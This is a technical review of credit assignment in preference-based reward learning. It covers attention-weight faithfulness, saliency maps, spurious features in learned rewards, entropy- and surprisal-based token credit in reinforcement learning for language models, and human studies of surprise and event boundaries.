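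They also argue that the rate at which attention fades with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their main comparison suggests that it does. Attention faded more slowly in OPT-1.3B than in LLaMA-1B, and at a distance of 80 tokens OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84 percent of trials, compared with 58.5 percent for LLaMA-1B. On the other hand, both models retrieved facts better at longer distances, where they gave the facts less attention. The facts were also further apart in those trials, so this comparison is confounded.

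These studies roughly agree with Serrano and Smith. Attention weights often contain information about what a model relies on, but researchers have to check how much for each model and task. Most of the evidence comes from language tasks, and none of these experiments tested a robot's world model.

### Weights with nowhere to go

Attention weights have to add up to 1, even when a layer has nothing useful to look up. Many language models put a large share of the weight on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. Xiao and colleagues named these tokens *attention sinks*. A sink can receive a large weight and contribute very little, because the model multiplies each weight by a value before adding up the results. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.01 adds 0.009, whereas a weight of 0.1 on a value of 2 adds 0.2.

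Dangal and Shakya encountered this when they averaged attention over every layer and head. In all three models they compared, average attention at a distance of 95 tokens was more than 80 percent below its level at 5 tokens. At exactly 100 tokens, it jumped to 2.6 times the 5-token level in OPT-1.3B and 3.7 times in LLaMA-1B. The token 100 positions back was sometimes the first token, and they left that distance out of their analysis.

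Hindsight PRIOR also averages attention weights over layers. Suppose a world model has four layers, and two of them each put 80 percent of their weight on the first step of a clip. That step's average weight would be at least 0.4, so it would receive at least 40 percent of the predicted return, whatever happened in it. Clips can start at almost any moment, so the robot might just be crossing the hall in that step.

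In Verma and Metcalf's tests, a variant with rescaled weights, which capped each step's share at about 5 percent, performed about as well as the original. This counts against a sink this large, because a sink of 40 percent would have made the two versions very different. Either there was no such sink, or the method's performance hardly depends on where the credit goes. Plotting the average weight at each position over many unrelated clips would show whether there was a sink.

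### Saliency maps and their checks

A *saliency map* shows which parts of an input most affect a model's output. Some methods compute it from gradients, while others blur or cover part of the image and measure how much the output changes. Unlike attention weights, these maps are calculated from the output itself, so they might seem to avoid the problem.

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and drew the maps again. Some methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Those maps mostly showed features of the image, such as its edges, and could not be good evidence of what the network had learned to use.

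In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps of agents that play video games. Only 3 of the 46 claims they collected from 11 papers had any further experimental support. They then tested some typical claims by changing the game itself, which avoids the unnatural images that blurring produces.

In *Breakout*, a saliency map often highlights the gap in the wall of bricks, which people have taken to mean that the agent aims at such tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay highlighted when it moves. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened on one side and strengthened on the other. In *Amidar*, a maze game, they varied the enemies' distance from the player. The maps had seemed to highlight nearby enemies more, but the correlation between distance and highlighting was between −0.06 and 0.04.

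Results for the displayed score in *Amidar* were more mixed. The maps highlighted the score almost constantly, and the agent played worse when Atrey and colleagues reset it, held it constant or replaced it with random numbers. The maps had therefore correctly highlighted something the agent used. But the highlighting stayed much the same under all these changes, while the damage to the agent's play varied a great deal, so the maps didn't show how the agent used the score.

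Some later work ties maps more closely to behaviour. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the highlighting on each object and track the totals during training. They use the same test images throughout, so any change in the totals must come from the network. They also compare several mapping methods and test how agents behave when the game changes. Differences in the maps went along with measurable differences in behaviour, which is better evidence for the maps than a few selected examples would be.

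### What the scores cannot guarantee

Better experiments cannot remove every limit of attribution methods. One common family, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients, divides the whole difference between the model's output and a baseline output among the inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that these methods can do no better than guessing on some basic questions about a model.

A reward model with one input shows how attribution shares can mislead. Suppose it scores the robot only by speed, giving 0 to a robot at rest and 1 at the current speed. The shares have to add up to 1, so speed gets the full 1, whether going faster would raise or lower the score. The share therefore can't show whether a faster robot would score higher, but running the model at a higher speed can.

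Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain why simpler scores are also not guaranteed to show what a model relies on. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but people usually want to know what would happen if part of the input were absent. Removing that part tests this directly, but if the model has never seen an input with a gap, its output partly reflects how it handles unfamiliar inputs. Madsen and colleagues therefore hide random words during training so that the model learns to handle missing words.

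### Looking inside a learned reward

Researchers can also use these tools to check a learned reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) computed saliency maps for reward functions and used hand-made inputs to test what the maps suggested. They trained each function to predict the true reward from recordings of an expert. This should be easier than learning from people's choices, so its failures suggest that preference-based rewards may also fail.

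In one small grid, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward depended on where the goal was before the move and whether the agent covered it afterwards. A gradient map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the reward model had learned to give 1 whenever no goal was visible, since an agent standing on the goal hides it.

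They tested this with images that would not occur in the game. When they removed the goal, the function gave a reward of nearly 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they showed both goals, it gave nearly 0, although the agent had just reached one of them. With many goals, the reward became negative. The function had learned to lower the reward when goals were visible, which happened to produce the right rewards during training.

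Even so, a policy trained on this reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, including in a new grid with two goals. Reaching a goal there earned about 0, but everything else earned slightly less, so going to a goal was still the best choice. The learned reward would fail badly in a grid with an object that destroys all the goals, because the agent would go straight to that object.

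The Atari game *Seaquest* gave a similar result. The learned reward relied mainly on the score display, which changes at the same moment as the reward. In *Breakout*, the display changes one step later, so the learned reward had to depend on the ball. Removing the display made the *Seaquest* reward much noisier and left the *Breakout* reward unchanged, which was consistent with the maps. But an agent trained on the noisy reward still scored 540, compared with 712 for one trained with the display in view.

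Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can show when a reward's output will change, but not whether the change matters for behaviour. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the outputs greatly but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the outputs only slightly but send the agent to the wrong place. Likewise, finding that a reward learned with Hindsight PRIOR depends on the child on the floor would not show whether the robot will slow down.

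### When the latest state is enough

The debate over text models shows that attention can be unfaithful. For Hindsight PRIOR, there is also a reason to think that perfectly faithful attention would be of little use. If the internal description that the world model received in the main tests is complete, the process is *Markovian*, which means that the latest state and action contain everything the past can tell about the next state:

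$$P(s_{T+1}\mid s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_T,a_T)=P(s_{T+1}\mid s_T,a_T)$$

Earlier steps then have no influence on the prediction, so faithful weights would be close to 0 for all of them and close to 1 for the last. In the tea example, the targets would be 0 for crossing the hall, 0 for slowing beside the child and 3 for setting down the tea. Setting down the tea gets the 3 because it is the last step in the clip, not because it completes the delivery. If the clip ended one step later, with the robot reversing out of the bedroom, the reversing would get all 3.

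Over many clips, this would give almost no guidance. The reward function takes a state and an action as input, but not their position in the clip. Suppose a state appears equally often at each position in clips of 50 steps. Its target would be the clip's whole return 1 time in 50 and zero the rest of the time, so the best single reward for it would be a fiftieth of the average return of the clips that end in that state. That is roughly an equal split of the return, which Verma and Metcalf tested and found worse than attention.

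So in tasks where the latest state is nearly enough to predict the next one, making the weights more faithful could make Hindsight PRIOR worse. Its advantage over an equal split would have to come from something in the weights other than each step's influence on the next state.

The premise may not hold exactly, because the simulator's description may leave out something useful, such as a contact force, and the encoder may lose more. An earlier step could help the model recover what is missing. Attention to that step might faithfully show what the model relies on, but it would partly measure the gaps in the description or the encoder. For example, a step could become important because the robot's elbow was easier to see in the data at that point, even if nothing of interest happened.

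### What the weights in Hindsight PRIOR may measure

Verma and Metcalf treat it as a good sign that their world model attends to earlier states. But if the transitions are Markovian, the model is giving weight to states that are unnecessary for its forecast.

A transformer can easily do this, because each layer adds its result to what the model has already stored. Once one layer has looked up the latest state, later layers can keep that information without attending to it again. Suppose a model has ten layers and a clip has 50 steps. One layer puts all its weight on the last step, and the other nine spread theirs evenly and contribute nothing to the forecast. The average weight on the last step is

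$$\frac{1 + 9\times 0.02}{10} = 0.118$$

and every other step gets 0.018. Together, the first 49 steps receive 88 percent of the weight, although the forecast depends entirely on the last one.

The weights could also reflect how similar states are, since attention matches queries with keys, or how recent a step is. Either might help a reward model. For instance, similar states often deserve similar rewards, so a score based on similarity might smooth the reward usefully. That would explain the gains in the tests even if the method doesn't find the steps that predictions depend on.

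Verma and Metcalf's direct evidence about the attention weights is qualitative. They report that in Atari and robot-arm tasks, the states their model attended to overlapped significantly with the states that mattered for the task. Their detailed example, the jump in *Montezuma's Revenge*, is a favourable one because a single image of a character in mid-air does not show its speed or direction. Robine and colleagues' original model received several frames at once, which would supply some of that information, but Verma and Metcalf say they did not stack frames. If their model saw one frame at a time, it needed earlier frames to predict the jump. It has much less need of earlier states in a robot-arm task with a nearly complete state description.

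### A deletion test for the world model

Deleting steps from the history would show whether the attention weights reflect what the model relies on. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful template from language models. The method removes one unit of a model's reasoning at a time, such as a sentence, runs the model again, and measures how much the log probability of each later unit changes. It then fits a simple linear model to these changes to score each pair of units. In tests with four models and five datasets, these scores matched the models' behaviour better than scores from the other methods tested.

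For Hindsight PRIOR, the test would take a clip, blank out one step at a time, and compare the world model's forecasts with and without it. With *h* for the full history and *h*<sub>−t</sub> for the history without step *t*, the influence of that step is

$$I_t = D_{KL}\left(P(s_{T+1}\mid h)\,\|\,P(s_{T+1}\mid h_{-t})\right)$$

A 50-step clip requires 51 runs of the model, one on the full clip and one with each step deleted. Researchers could then compare the ranking of steps by *I* with the ranking by attention, over many clips and several training runs. They should also compare it with a ranking that favours recent steps, since attention and *I* might agree only because both favour recent steps.

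The world model would need training on inputs with random gaps, for the reason Madsen and colleagues give. The test should blank out a step's contents but keep its place in the sequence, because removing an attention sink would shift its attention weight to other steps and could disturb the forecast. It should also blank out some steps together, in case two of them carry the same information.

The first claim behind Hindsight PRIOR holds for that model if the deletions pick out the same steps as the attention weights, and fails if nearly all the influence falls on the last step while attention is spread out. Training the reward with *I*, scaled to sum to 1, in place of attention would then test whether the method's gains depend on the attention weights being faithful. If the near-Markov argument is right, this version should do about as well as an equal split.

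Deletion would still miss one kind of influence that Verma and Metcalf probably have in mind when they look for states that best summarise a clip. When the robot turns left at the fork, the next state already shows it in the left corridor, so deleting the turn leaves the forecast unchanged. But if the robot had turned right, the rest of the clip would have been different. To measure this influence, researchers would change the turn and let the world model generate the rest of the clip. The effect could be large even in a perfectly Markovian world. Attention at the end of the clip cannot measure it, because by then the model has the real later states as input.

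## Do the steps a model finds hard to predict deserve the credit?

Giving credit by surprisal or entropy avoids the problems with attention weights, but it works only if the steps that were hard to predict are the ones that made the behaviour good or bad. The most direct recent tests of this come from language models that learn to solve mathematics problems through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes out its reasoning one token at a time, and a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A solution can run to thousands of tokens, so a single reward for all of them leaves the same credit assignment problem as a person's choice between two clips.

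The standard algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each problem, often 8 or 16, and scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. Every token in a solution then gets that solution's score. Training makes the tokens of above-average solutions more likely and those of below-average solutions less likely. DAPO, a later variant, works in much the same way.

In these experiments, a program checks whether the answer is correct, and nobody judges the reasoning by values such as honesty or consideration. A language model's next token is also its own next action, so high entropy means that the model is undecided about what to do. A robot's world model, by contrast, can be just as uncertain about a curtain that the robot doesn't control. The results therefore help show whether undecided choices deserve credit, but tell us much less about whether unpredictable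 surroundings do.

### Training only on the forks

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that the open model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For just over half of the tokens, the entropy was below 0.01, which means the model gave nearly all the probability to one token. The tokens with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings, bits of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Those with the highest included "suppose", "however", "since" and "wait", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these *forking tokens*.

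They tested whether "forks" was a fitting name by changing how randomly the model chose its tokens. More randomness at the forks improved accuracy, and less reduced it. More randomness at the other tokens helped far less and could make the model write nonsense.

They then trained models on only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this did about as well as training on every token. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it scored about 5 points higher on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, and with a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 7.7 and 11.0 points higher. Training on only the other 80 percent did much worse. Using the top 10 or 50 percent also did worse than using the top 20.

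This is good evidence that most of the useful learning happens at uncertain tokens, but weaker evidence that those tokens decide whether the answer is right, because the rule also affects how widely the model explores. Wang and colleagues suggest that the top 20 percent of tokens help exploration, while updates on the others may hinder it. The gain seems to depend on the model. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same rule on six sets of problems. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 24.5 percent with or without it, while an 8-billion-parameter model improved by about 3 points.

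### A ceiling on credit

There is a theoretical reason to expect little from tokens the model is sure of. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, define ideal credit by looking back from the result. Once the reward is known, how much does it change the probability that the model took a particular action at a given step? Averaged over actions and rewards, the change is the *mutual information* between the action A and the reward R, given everything so far, s. Building on work by Arumugam and colleagues from 2021, they show that entropy limits it:

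$$I(A;R\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid s,R) \le H(A\mid s)$$

The first entropy is the uncertainty about the action before the reward is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second cannot be negative, so knowing the reward cannot remove more uncertainty than there was. If a model nearly always takes the same action, we can learn almost nothing from the reward about which action the model took.

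Entropy sets only an upper bound on a token's credit, so a token with high entropy may deserve none. If a model gives "so" and "thus" equal probability, the token has a full bit of entropy, but its mutual information with the answer is zero if the answer will be the same either way. He et al. therefore describe entropy as a ceiling and "not an estimator of token credit itself".

The training rule also changes the model less at tokens it is confident about. When the model writes a token to which it gave probability π, the update to that token's raw score is proportional to 1 − π. A token with a probability of 0.999 therefore gets about a thousandth of the maximum update, even when every token in the solution carries the same credit. Ignoring the 80 percent of tokens where the model is most confident therefore discards much less than 80 percent of the learning signal.

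### What happens when a token changes

A more direct way to test whether a token matters is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, took correct solutions, replaced one token with the model's second choice, and let the model finish from there. If the final answer became wrong, they counted the token as a cause of the success. They then ranked the tokens in 500 solutions by several measures of importance, including entropy. At every cut-off, the top-ranked tokens included substantially fewer of these causes when ranked by entropy than when ranked by either of the two measures Li and colleagues had developed.

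The more accurate of their measures blanks out a token and records the change in the model's distribution over final answers, much like the deletion test for world models. The cheaper one estimates the same effect from gradients. Li and colleagues also used each measure to divide credit during training, with these average scores on five sets of problems:

| How GRPO divides credit among tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
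|---|---|---|
| Equally | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| At random | 51.1 | 56.8 |
| By entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 |
| By effect on the answer, from gradients | 53.2 | 59.2 |
| By effect on the answer, from blanking out tokens | 53.7 | 59.5 |

Entropy helped, but its gain was only half the best measure's on one model and about a quarter on the other. Random weights did not help, so it mattered which tokens got more credit. The ranking test somewhat favours the new measures, because both the test and the measures work by disturbing tokens and looking at the answer. The training scores are less open to that objection. Blanking out tokens made training take 4.2 times as long per token, whereas entropy adds almost no time.

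Surprisal, tested separately, did worse than entropy. In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with agents that play ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, by typing commands such as "go to shelf". Their method weights each token in a command by comparing the model's probability for it with and without information about what the command led to. To check the weights, they replaced the highest-weighted quarter of a command's tokens with random words of the same part of speech and similar frequency, then let the agent play on. They did the same with the lowest-weighted quarter.

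Ma and colleagues replaced tokens in 500 commands that had helped the agent. Replacing the highly weighted tokens reduced the return by 13.7 points more than replacing the others. When they sorted the tokens by surprisal instead, the difference was 4.8 points. Among tokens of similar surprisal, the difference between high and low weights was still 10.2 points, so surprisal accounts for little of what the weights measure. They also tested how well the change in return revealed which quarter of the tokens they had replaced, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The weights scored 0.65 and surprisal scored 0.53. For 500 commands that had set the agent back, the scores were 0.60 and 0.52.

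Surprisal was therefore close to useless for finding the important words within a command. The test did not cover whether surprising commands matter more than expected ones, which is closer to the question a method for robot clips would have to address. Even 0.65 is modest, and Ma and colleagues warn that verbs and object names tend to have high weights and would matter to any command.

One explanation for surprisal's poor showing is that a rare token means different things in different places. Where the model is nearly certain, it may be a slip, but where many continuations are possible, almost any token will have a low probability. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, therefore compare a token's surprisal with the entropy at that point:

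$$\mathrm{RSI} = 1 - \frac{\text{surprisal}}{\text{entropy}}$$

This *relative surprisal index* is 0 when the token was as surprising as the model should have expected, close to 1 when it was very predictable, and negative when it was more surprising than expected. Lv and colleagues train only on tokens within an interval around 0. This method scored 2 to 3 points higher than GRPO across three model sizes and also beat the top-20-percent rule. The gain suggests that neither quantity is enough on its own, though the index doesn't measure whether a token was right.

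*TIDE* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses another combination, multiplying the entropy at a token by how far the model's probabilities there have moved from those of a reference model. In 500 successful solutions, disturbing the 5 percent of tokens with the highest scores lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, the largest effect of a direct change, compared with 3.2 points for a random 5 percent. The score therefore identifies tokens that the answer depends on.

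It is harder to say how much of that is due to entropy. In training runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems was 36 percent with either equal or random weights. It rose to 39 percent with entropy alone, 40 percent with deviation from the reference model alone, and 43 percent with both. The researchers also labelled pivotal tokens, partly with a judge model and partly by testing whether changing the token altered the outcome. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the combined score reached 0.80 at identifying these tokens, compared with 0.68 for deviation alone and 0.62 for a score based on attention weights. That comparison did not include entropy alone.

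### Confident mistakes

Li and colleagues ran their replacement test on correct solutions, and the 17.6-point drop also came from successful ones. In failed solutions, the tokens that deserve blame may be ones the model was sure of. Zhang and colleagues examined tokens where the model had moved far from the reference model. Of these tokens, 67 percent were wrong where the model's entropy was low, compared with 23 percent where it was high. In one solution, the model stated with hardly any uncertainty that 37 is divisible by 4.

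Their method sensibly gives such a token little credit when the final answer happens to be right. In a failed solution, however, the score is entropy multiplied by closeness to the reference model. A confident mistake far from the reference scores low on both, so it receives one of the smallest shares of the blame. Zhang and colleagues did not test this part of the method separately.

Yeo and colleagues took correct and incorrect solutions to 20 moderately hard problems and found a high-entropy stretch and a low-entropy stretch in each, both 32 tokens long. They then had the model restart 64 times from just before each stretch. With an 8-billion-parameter model, restarting a failed solution before a high-entropy stretch led to a correct answer 15.9 percent of the time. Restarting before a low-entropy stretch did so only 3.2 percent of the time, because the model tended to repeat the same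 failure.

An earlier mistake could also produce this pattern, if the model becomes confident after going wrong. But the two kinds of stretch came at similar points in the solutions, which makes it less likely that the confident ones simply came later. Yeo and colleagues also report that failed solutions could still recover at the confident stretches if the model took a better path, which it hardly ever did, instead of its usual continuation.

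They then varied where training assigned credit for correct solutions and blame for incorrect ones. The table gives the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on six sets of problems.

| Credit for correct solutions | Blame mostly on confident tokens | Equal blame | Blame mostly on uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on uncertain tokens | 31.0 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Equal | 26.1 | 24.5 | 22.9 |
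| Mostly on confident tokens | 24.0 | 23.1 | 22.6 |

In every row of the table, the model did best when confident tokens took most of the blame. When uncertain tokens got the credit, moving the blame from uncertain to confident tokens raised accuracy by 5.6 points. A rule that always favours hard-to-predict steps corresponds to the top right corner, where accuracy was well below the best result. Yeo and colleagues also report that replacing entropy with surprisal in their method made training unstable.

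He and colleagues got a different result when they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on one kind of token at a time. Using only failed solutions, training on the uncertain tokens worked about 1.5 times faster than training on the confident ones and ended with higher accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems. The results may differ because the studies used different models and Yeo and colleagues trained on successes and failures together. Both studies found that credit for successes is better placed on uncertain tokens. The evidence on failures is mixed, which matters for preference labels because they always involve a clip that somebody liked less.

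### How likely a different choice is, and how much it would matter

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, offer an explanation of why entropy works as well as it does and where it falls short. Let Q be the chance of a correct answer after a particular next token. The *forking value* ν of a position is the variance of Q over the tokens the model might choose there, and it is the product of two factors:

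$$\nu = \mathrm{Var}(Q) = C\,\kappa, \qquad C = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

C is the chance that the model would choose two different tokens if it chose twice. The other factor, κ, is half the average squared gap in Q between two different choices, so it reflects how much the difference would matter. For any one problem, the expected forking values along a solution add up to the variance of the reward, so they divide a fixed total among the tokens.

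C can be computed directly from the model's probabilities, but measuring κ requires experiments. Zhao and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B-Base at sampled positions, tried several next tokens, and let the model finish each version. They ranked the tokens in each solution by entropy. The top 20 percent held 68 percent of the forking value in correct solutions and 63 percent in wrong ones, which supports the choice of tokens in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*.

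Most of that pattern came from C, which fell exponentially down the ranking. The consequence κ was about six times its usual level in the top 0.25 percent of tokens (roughly two per solution) and about twice the usual level a little further down. It was flat over most of the rest of the top 20 percent, and below that the estimates were too noisy to show a trend. So beyond a small group at the top, higher entropy meant that a different choice was more likely, but there was no clear evidence that the choice mattered more.

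This also helps explain why entropy did poorly in Li and colleagues' replacement test. That test forces the model to take its second choice, however unlikely, so it mainly measures how much a change affects the answer. If a model gives nearly all its probability to 7 as the next digit, the entropy at that point is close to zero, but replacing the 7 with an 8 may well ruin the answer.

Ranking tokens by entropy is still useful for training. Zhao and colleagues gave each token a weight that halves with every 10 percent down the ranking in correct solutions and every 14 percent in wrong ones. Over three training seeds, this beat DAPO by 9 to 11 points on the AIME problems and by 7.7 points on a broader set, but its solutions were longer, so it trained on about twice as many tokens. In single runs, randomizing the order lowered scores by 3 to 8 points, and reversing it lowered them by 16 to 18.

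### A harmful habit

The weakness of entropy is easiest to see in a choice that is both bad and nearly certain. Suppose the delivery robot speeds past the child on the hall floor with probability 0.999 and slows down with probability 0.001. The household gives the delivery a reward of 1 if the robot slows down and 0 if it does not. The entropy of the robot's choice is

$$H = -0.999\log_2 0.999 - 0.001\log_2 0.001 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

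Under the bound, then, this choice can receive at most 0.011 bits of credit on average. It receives the full amount because what the robot did can be determined exactly from the reward. For comparison, suppose the robot is equally likely to take either of two corridors, one leading to a good delivery 47 percent of the time and the other 53 percent.

| | Speeding past the child | Choosing a corridor |
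|---|---|---|
| Probability of the worse action | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a good delivery after the worse action | 0 | 0.47 |
| Chance of a good delivery after the better action | 1 | 0.53 |
| Entropy | 0.011 bits | 1 bit |
| Forking value | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| Gain from always taking the better action | 0.999 | 0.03 |

Assigning credit in proportion to entropy would give the choice of corridor almost 90 times as much credit as the speeding, although slowing down would improve deliveries about 33 times as much as switching corridors. The forking value does not correct this, since it is about the same for both choices. It also depends on how often the robot would choose differently.

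The average of 0.011 bits comes mostly from runs that almost never happen. When the robot does slow down, the reward raises the probability of that action from 0.001 to 1, a change of about 10 bits. When it speeds, the reward raises the probability of speeding only from 0.999 to 1, or 0.0014 bits. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance that the robot slows down at least once is 1.6 percent. If it never does, all 16 attempts get the same reward and GRPO learns nothing from them. A method based on surprisal would pick out the rare good run, but the run's relative surprisal index would be about −870, so a filter that keeps only moderate values would discard it.

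The bound is therefore right about how little the robot can learn from its own attempts while the habit lasts, but it doesn't show whether the habit is bad. If the household preferred speeding, the rewards would swap and the entropy would still be 0.011 bits, because entropy measures how uncertain the model's choice is at a step, not how good that choice is.

People who compare clips can also judge behavior the robot rarely produces. If they saw a recording of another machine slowing down beside the child, most would probably prefer it at once. But a reward learner that divided credit according to the robot's own entropy would still start by giving the speeding almost no share of the return, and it would need further labels to correct that.

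## Do people judge behaviour by the states that matter for prediction?

Verma and Metcalf's experiments could not show whether the same states are important to a world model and to a person, because a program supplied the labels. In a direct test, people would compare clips, and researchers would identify the moments that decided each comparison and check whether a world model relied on them.

The closest experiments each cover part of this question, but none compared the steps that people's judgements depend on with the steps that a world model's predictions depend on. Psychologists have recorded where people look in a film, where they think one event ends and the next begins, and what they seek out in an unfamiliar maze. Computer scientists have compared game players' eye movements with what trained agents respond to, and have used people's choices to estimate how much each step of a clip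 counted.

### Surprise and the eye

Itti and Baldi (2005), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, defined surprise as the amount by which an observation changes an observer's beliefs. If M stands for the hypotheses the observer is considering and D for the new observation, the *Bayesian surprise* is

$$S = D_{KL}\left(P(M\mid D)\,\|\,P(M)\right)$$

Bayesian surprise can differ a lot from surprisal. Suppose a visitor thinks the delivery robot is equally likely to be careful (hitting a chair on 1 trip in 100) or clumsy (hitting one on half its trips). If it then hits a chair, the visitor's probability that it is clumsy rises from 0.5 to 0.98. The collision has a surprisal of about 2 bits and a Bayesian surprise of about 0.86 bits. Seeing the hall curtain in any one of its eight equally likely positions has a surprisal of 3 bits but a Bayesian surprise of zero, because each position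 is just as likely with a careful robot as with a clumsy one.

Eight people watched 50 clips of street scenes, video games and television while a camera tracked their eyes. Four people saw each clip. Of their 10,192 rapid eye movements, 72 percent landed on places that were more surprising than average. When all four viewers looked at the same place at once, the figure was 84 percent. Surprise distinguished the places people looked at from random places nearly 20 percent better than the next best of five other measures. The surprise maps had a few strong peaks, so probably fewer than half of all places were above average, and 72 percent would be further above chance than it seems. The effect was smaller in another sample from the same group, for which *Characterizing surprise in humans and monkeys* (Berg, Boehnke and colleagues, 2006) reported 59 percent for people.

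This is good evidence that surprise attracts people's gaze, but only for a simple kind of surprise. Itti and Baldi's model used 72 detectors for features such as colour, orientation and motion. It did not represent people or objects, so it could detect a flash of light but not an insult. It also predicted where on the screen people would look, whereas credit assignment requires identifying which moments mattered.

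The result gives less support to methods that use surprisal. Random pixels keep a high surprisal, but their Bayesian surprise soon fades as the viewer learns what to expect. Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022) found in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* that monkeys, much like humans, attend most to moderately surprising events, so more surprise does not always attract more attention.

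### Where one event ends and another begins

People watching a film of everyday activity can easily mark where one event ends and another begins, and they tend to agree on these points. Zacks, Kurby and colleagues (2011), in *Prediction Error Associated with the Perceptual Segmentation of Naturalistic Events*, tested whether prediction is also hard at these points. They showed viewers films of activities such as washing a car or putting up a tent, and stopped each film eight times. At each stop, viewers chose which of two pictures they expected to see in the film five seconds later. Half of the stops came just before boundaries that, on average, 59 percent of an earlier group had marked, and the other half came before moments that only about 1 percent had marked.

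When a boundary was coming, viewers chose the wrong picture more often, took longer and felt less confident. In one group of 24 viewers, accuracy dropped by an average of about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the drop across viewers, a large effect. But the films were stopped at their clearest cases, so the difference between ordinary moments is probably smaller.

Stopping a film also disturbs the viewer. Su, Bezdek and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Predictive Looking and Predictive Looking Errors in Everyday Activities* by tracking the eyes of 81 students during uninterrupted films. Where the students looked helped predict where the actor's hands would be up to nine seconds later. The moments when their gaze predicted the hands badly tended to be ones that other viewers had marked as boundaries. These errors accounted for 11 percent of the variance in how likely viewers were to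 mark a boundary.

Su and colleagues also compared the students' errors with those of a neural network trained on 18 hours of recordings to predict everyday activities. This comes close to comparing people with a world model. The two were positively related, but the network's errors accounted for only 0.1 percent of the variance in the students' errors. This may be partly because the students' errors had a separate value for each square of a grid on the screen, while the network had one error for each moment.

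Predictive models do better at finding the boundaries themselves. Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain*, used one model that starts a new event when its prediction error jumps and another that does so when its predictions become uncertain. Together, the models explained about 20 percent of the variance in where people placed boundaries, out of a possible maximum of about 36 percent, because people's judgements are not perfectly reliable. Uncertainty was the stronger predictor. However, *Dynamic data visualizations as events* cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which Bayesian surprise predicted boundaries better than either surprisal or entropy, so it is not settled which quantity matters most.

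Prediction failures may also accompany event boundaries without causing them. In Güler, Serin and Günseli's *Prediction error is out of context* (2025), people saw a series of pictures and later said which of two had come first, which is harder when the two belong to different events. When a single odd picture interrupted the series, accuracy was 64 percent for pairs from the same event and 57 percent for pairs from different events. The gap was larger, at 73 against 60 percent, when the type of picture and the task changed and then stayed the same for six pictures.

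In a further experiment, a counter showed people when the next change would come. The gap was 12 points with the counter and 11 points without it, so changes divided people's memories just as much when they were fully expected. The robot's arrival in the bedroom at eight every morning could so begin a new event even for a viewer who knew exactly when it would happen.

These studies give the prediction-based view some support, because people often think something new has begun when a model predicts poorly. But people can also care a lot about what happens in the middle of an event. The robot might pass the child on the floor halfway across the hall, while the viewer marks boundaries only at the doors.

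### What people seek out and what they learn from

Experiments on exploration separate several things that "standing out" can mean. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) call a state *novel* if a person has rarely encountered it, and *surprising* if it was unlikely given the previous state and action. A red robot that a household ordered last week is novel when it arrives, but not surprising.

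Twelve people searched for a goal image by clicking one of four discs under each picture, and each click led to another picture. They needed 118 clicks on average to find the goal for the first time, whereas random clicking would have taken about 10,000. A model in which novelty was rewarding predicted 51 percent of their choices during this search, compared with 46 percent for the best model of surprise-seeking and 25 percent for chance.

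Surprise seems to have changed how much people learned from a step, while reward and novelty determined what they sought. After people had found the goal five times, Xu and colleagues secretly swapped two of the pictures. The model that best fitted people's behaviour learned more than eight times as fast from highly surprising steps as from expected ones. It used the connections between pictures mainly to detect surprises, and only a little to plan. By analogy, a rater might revise an opinion of the robot mostly at surprising moments, but the surprise alone would not determine whether the opinion went up or down.

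Artificial agents that seek surprise can get stuck watching a noisy television. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people have the same weakness, using a maze of 61 pictures. Fifty of these formed a region with no rewards, where most clicks led to another picture at random. Participants knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the maze almost always led them to the same one.

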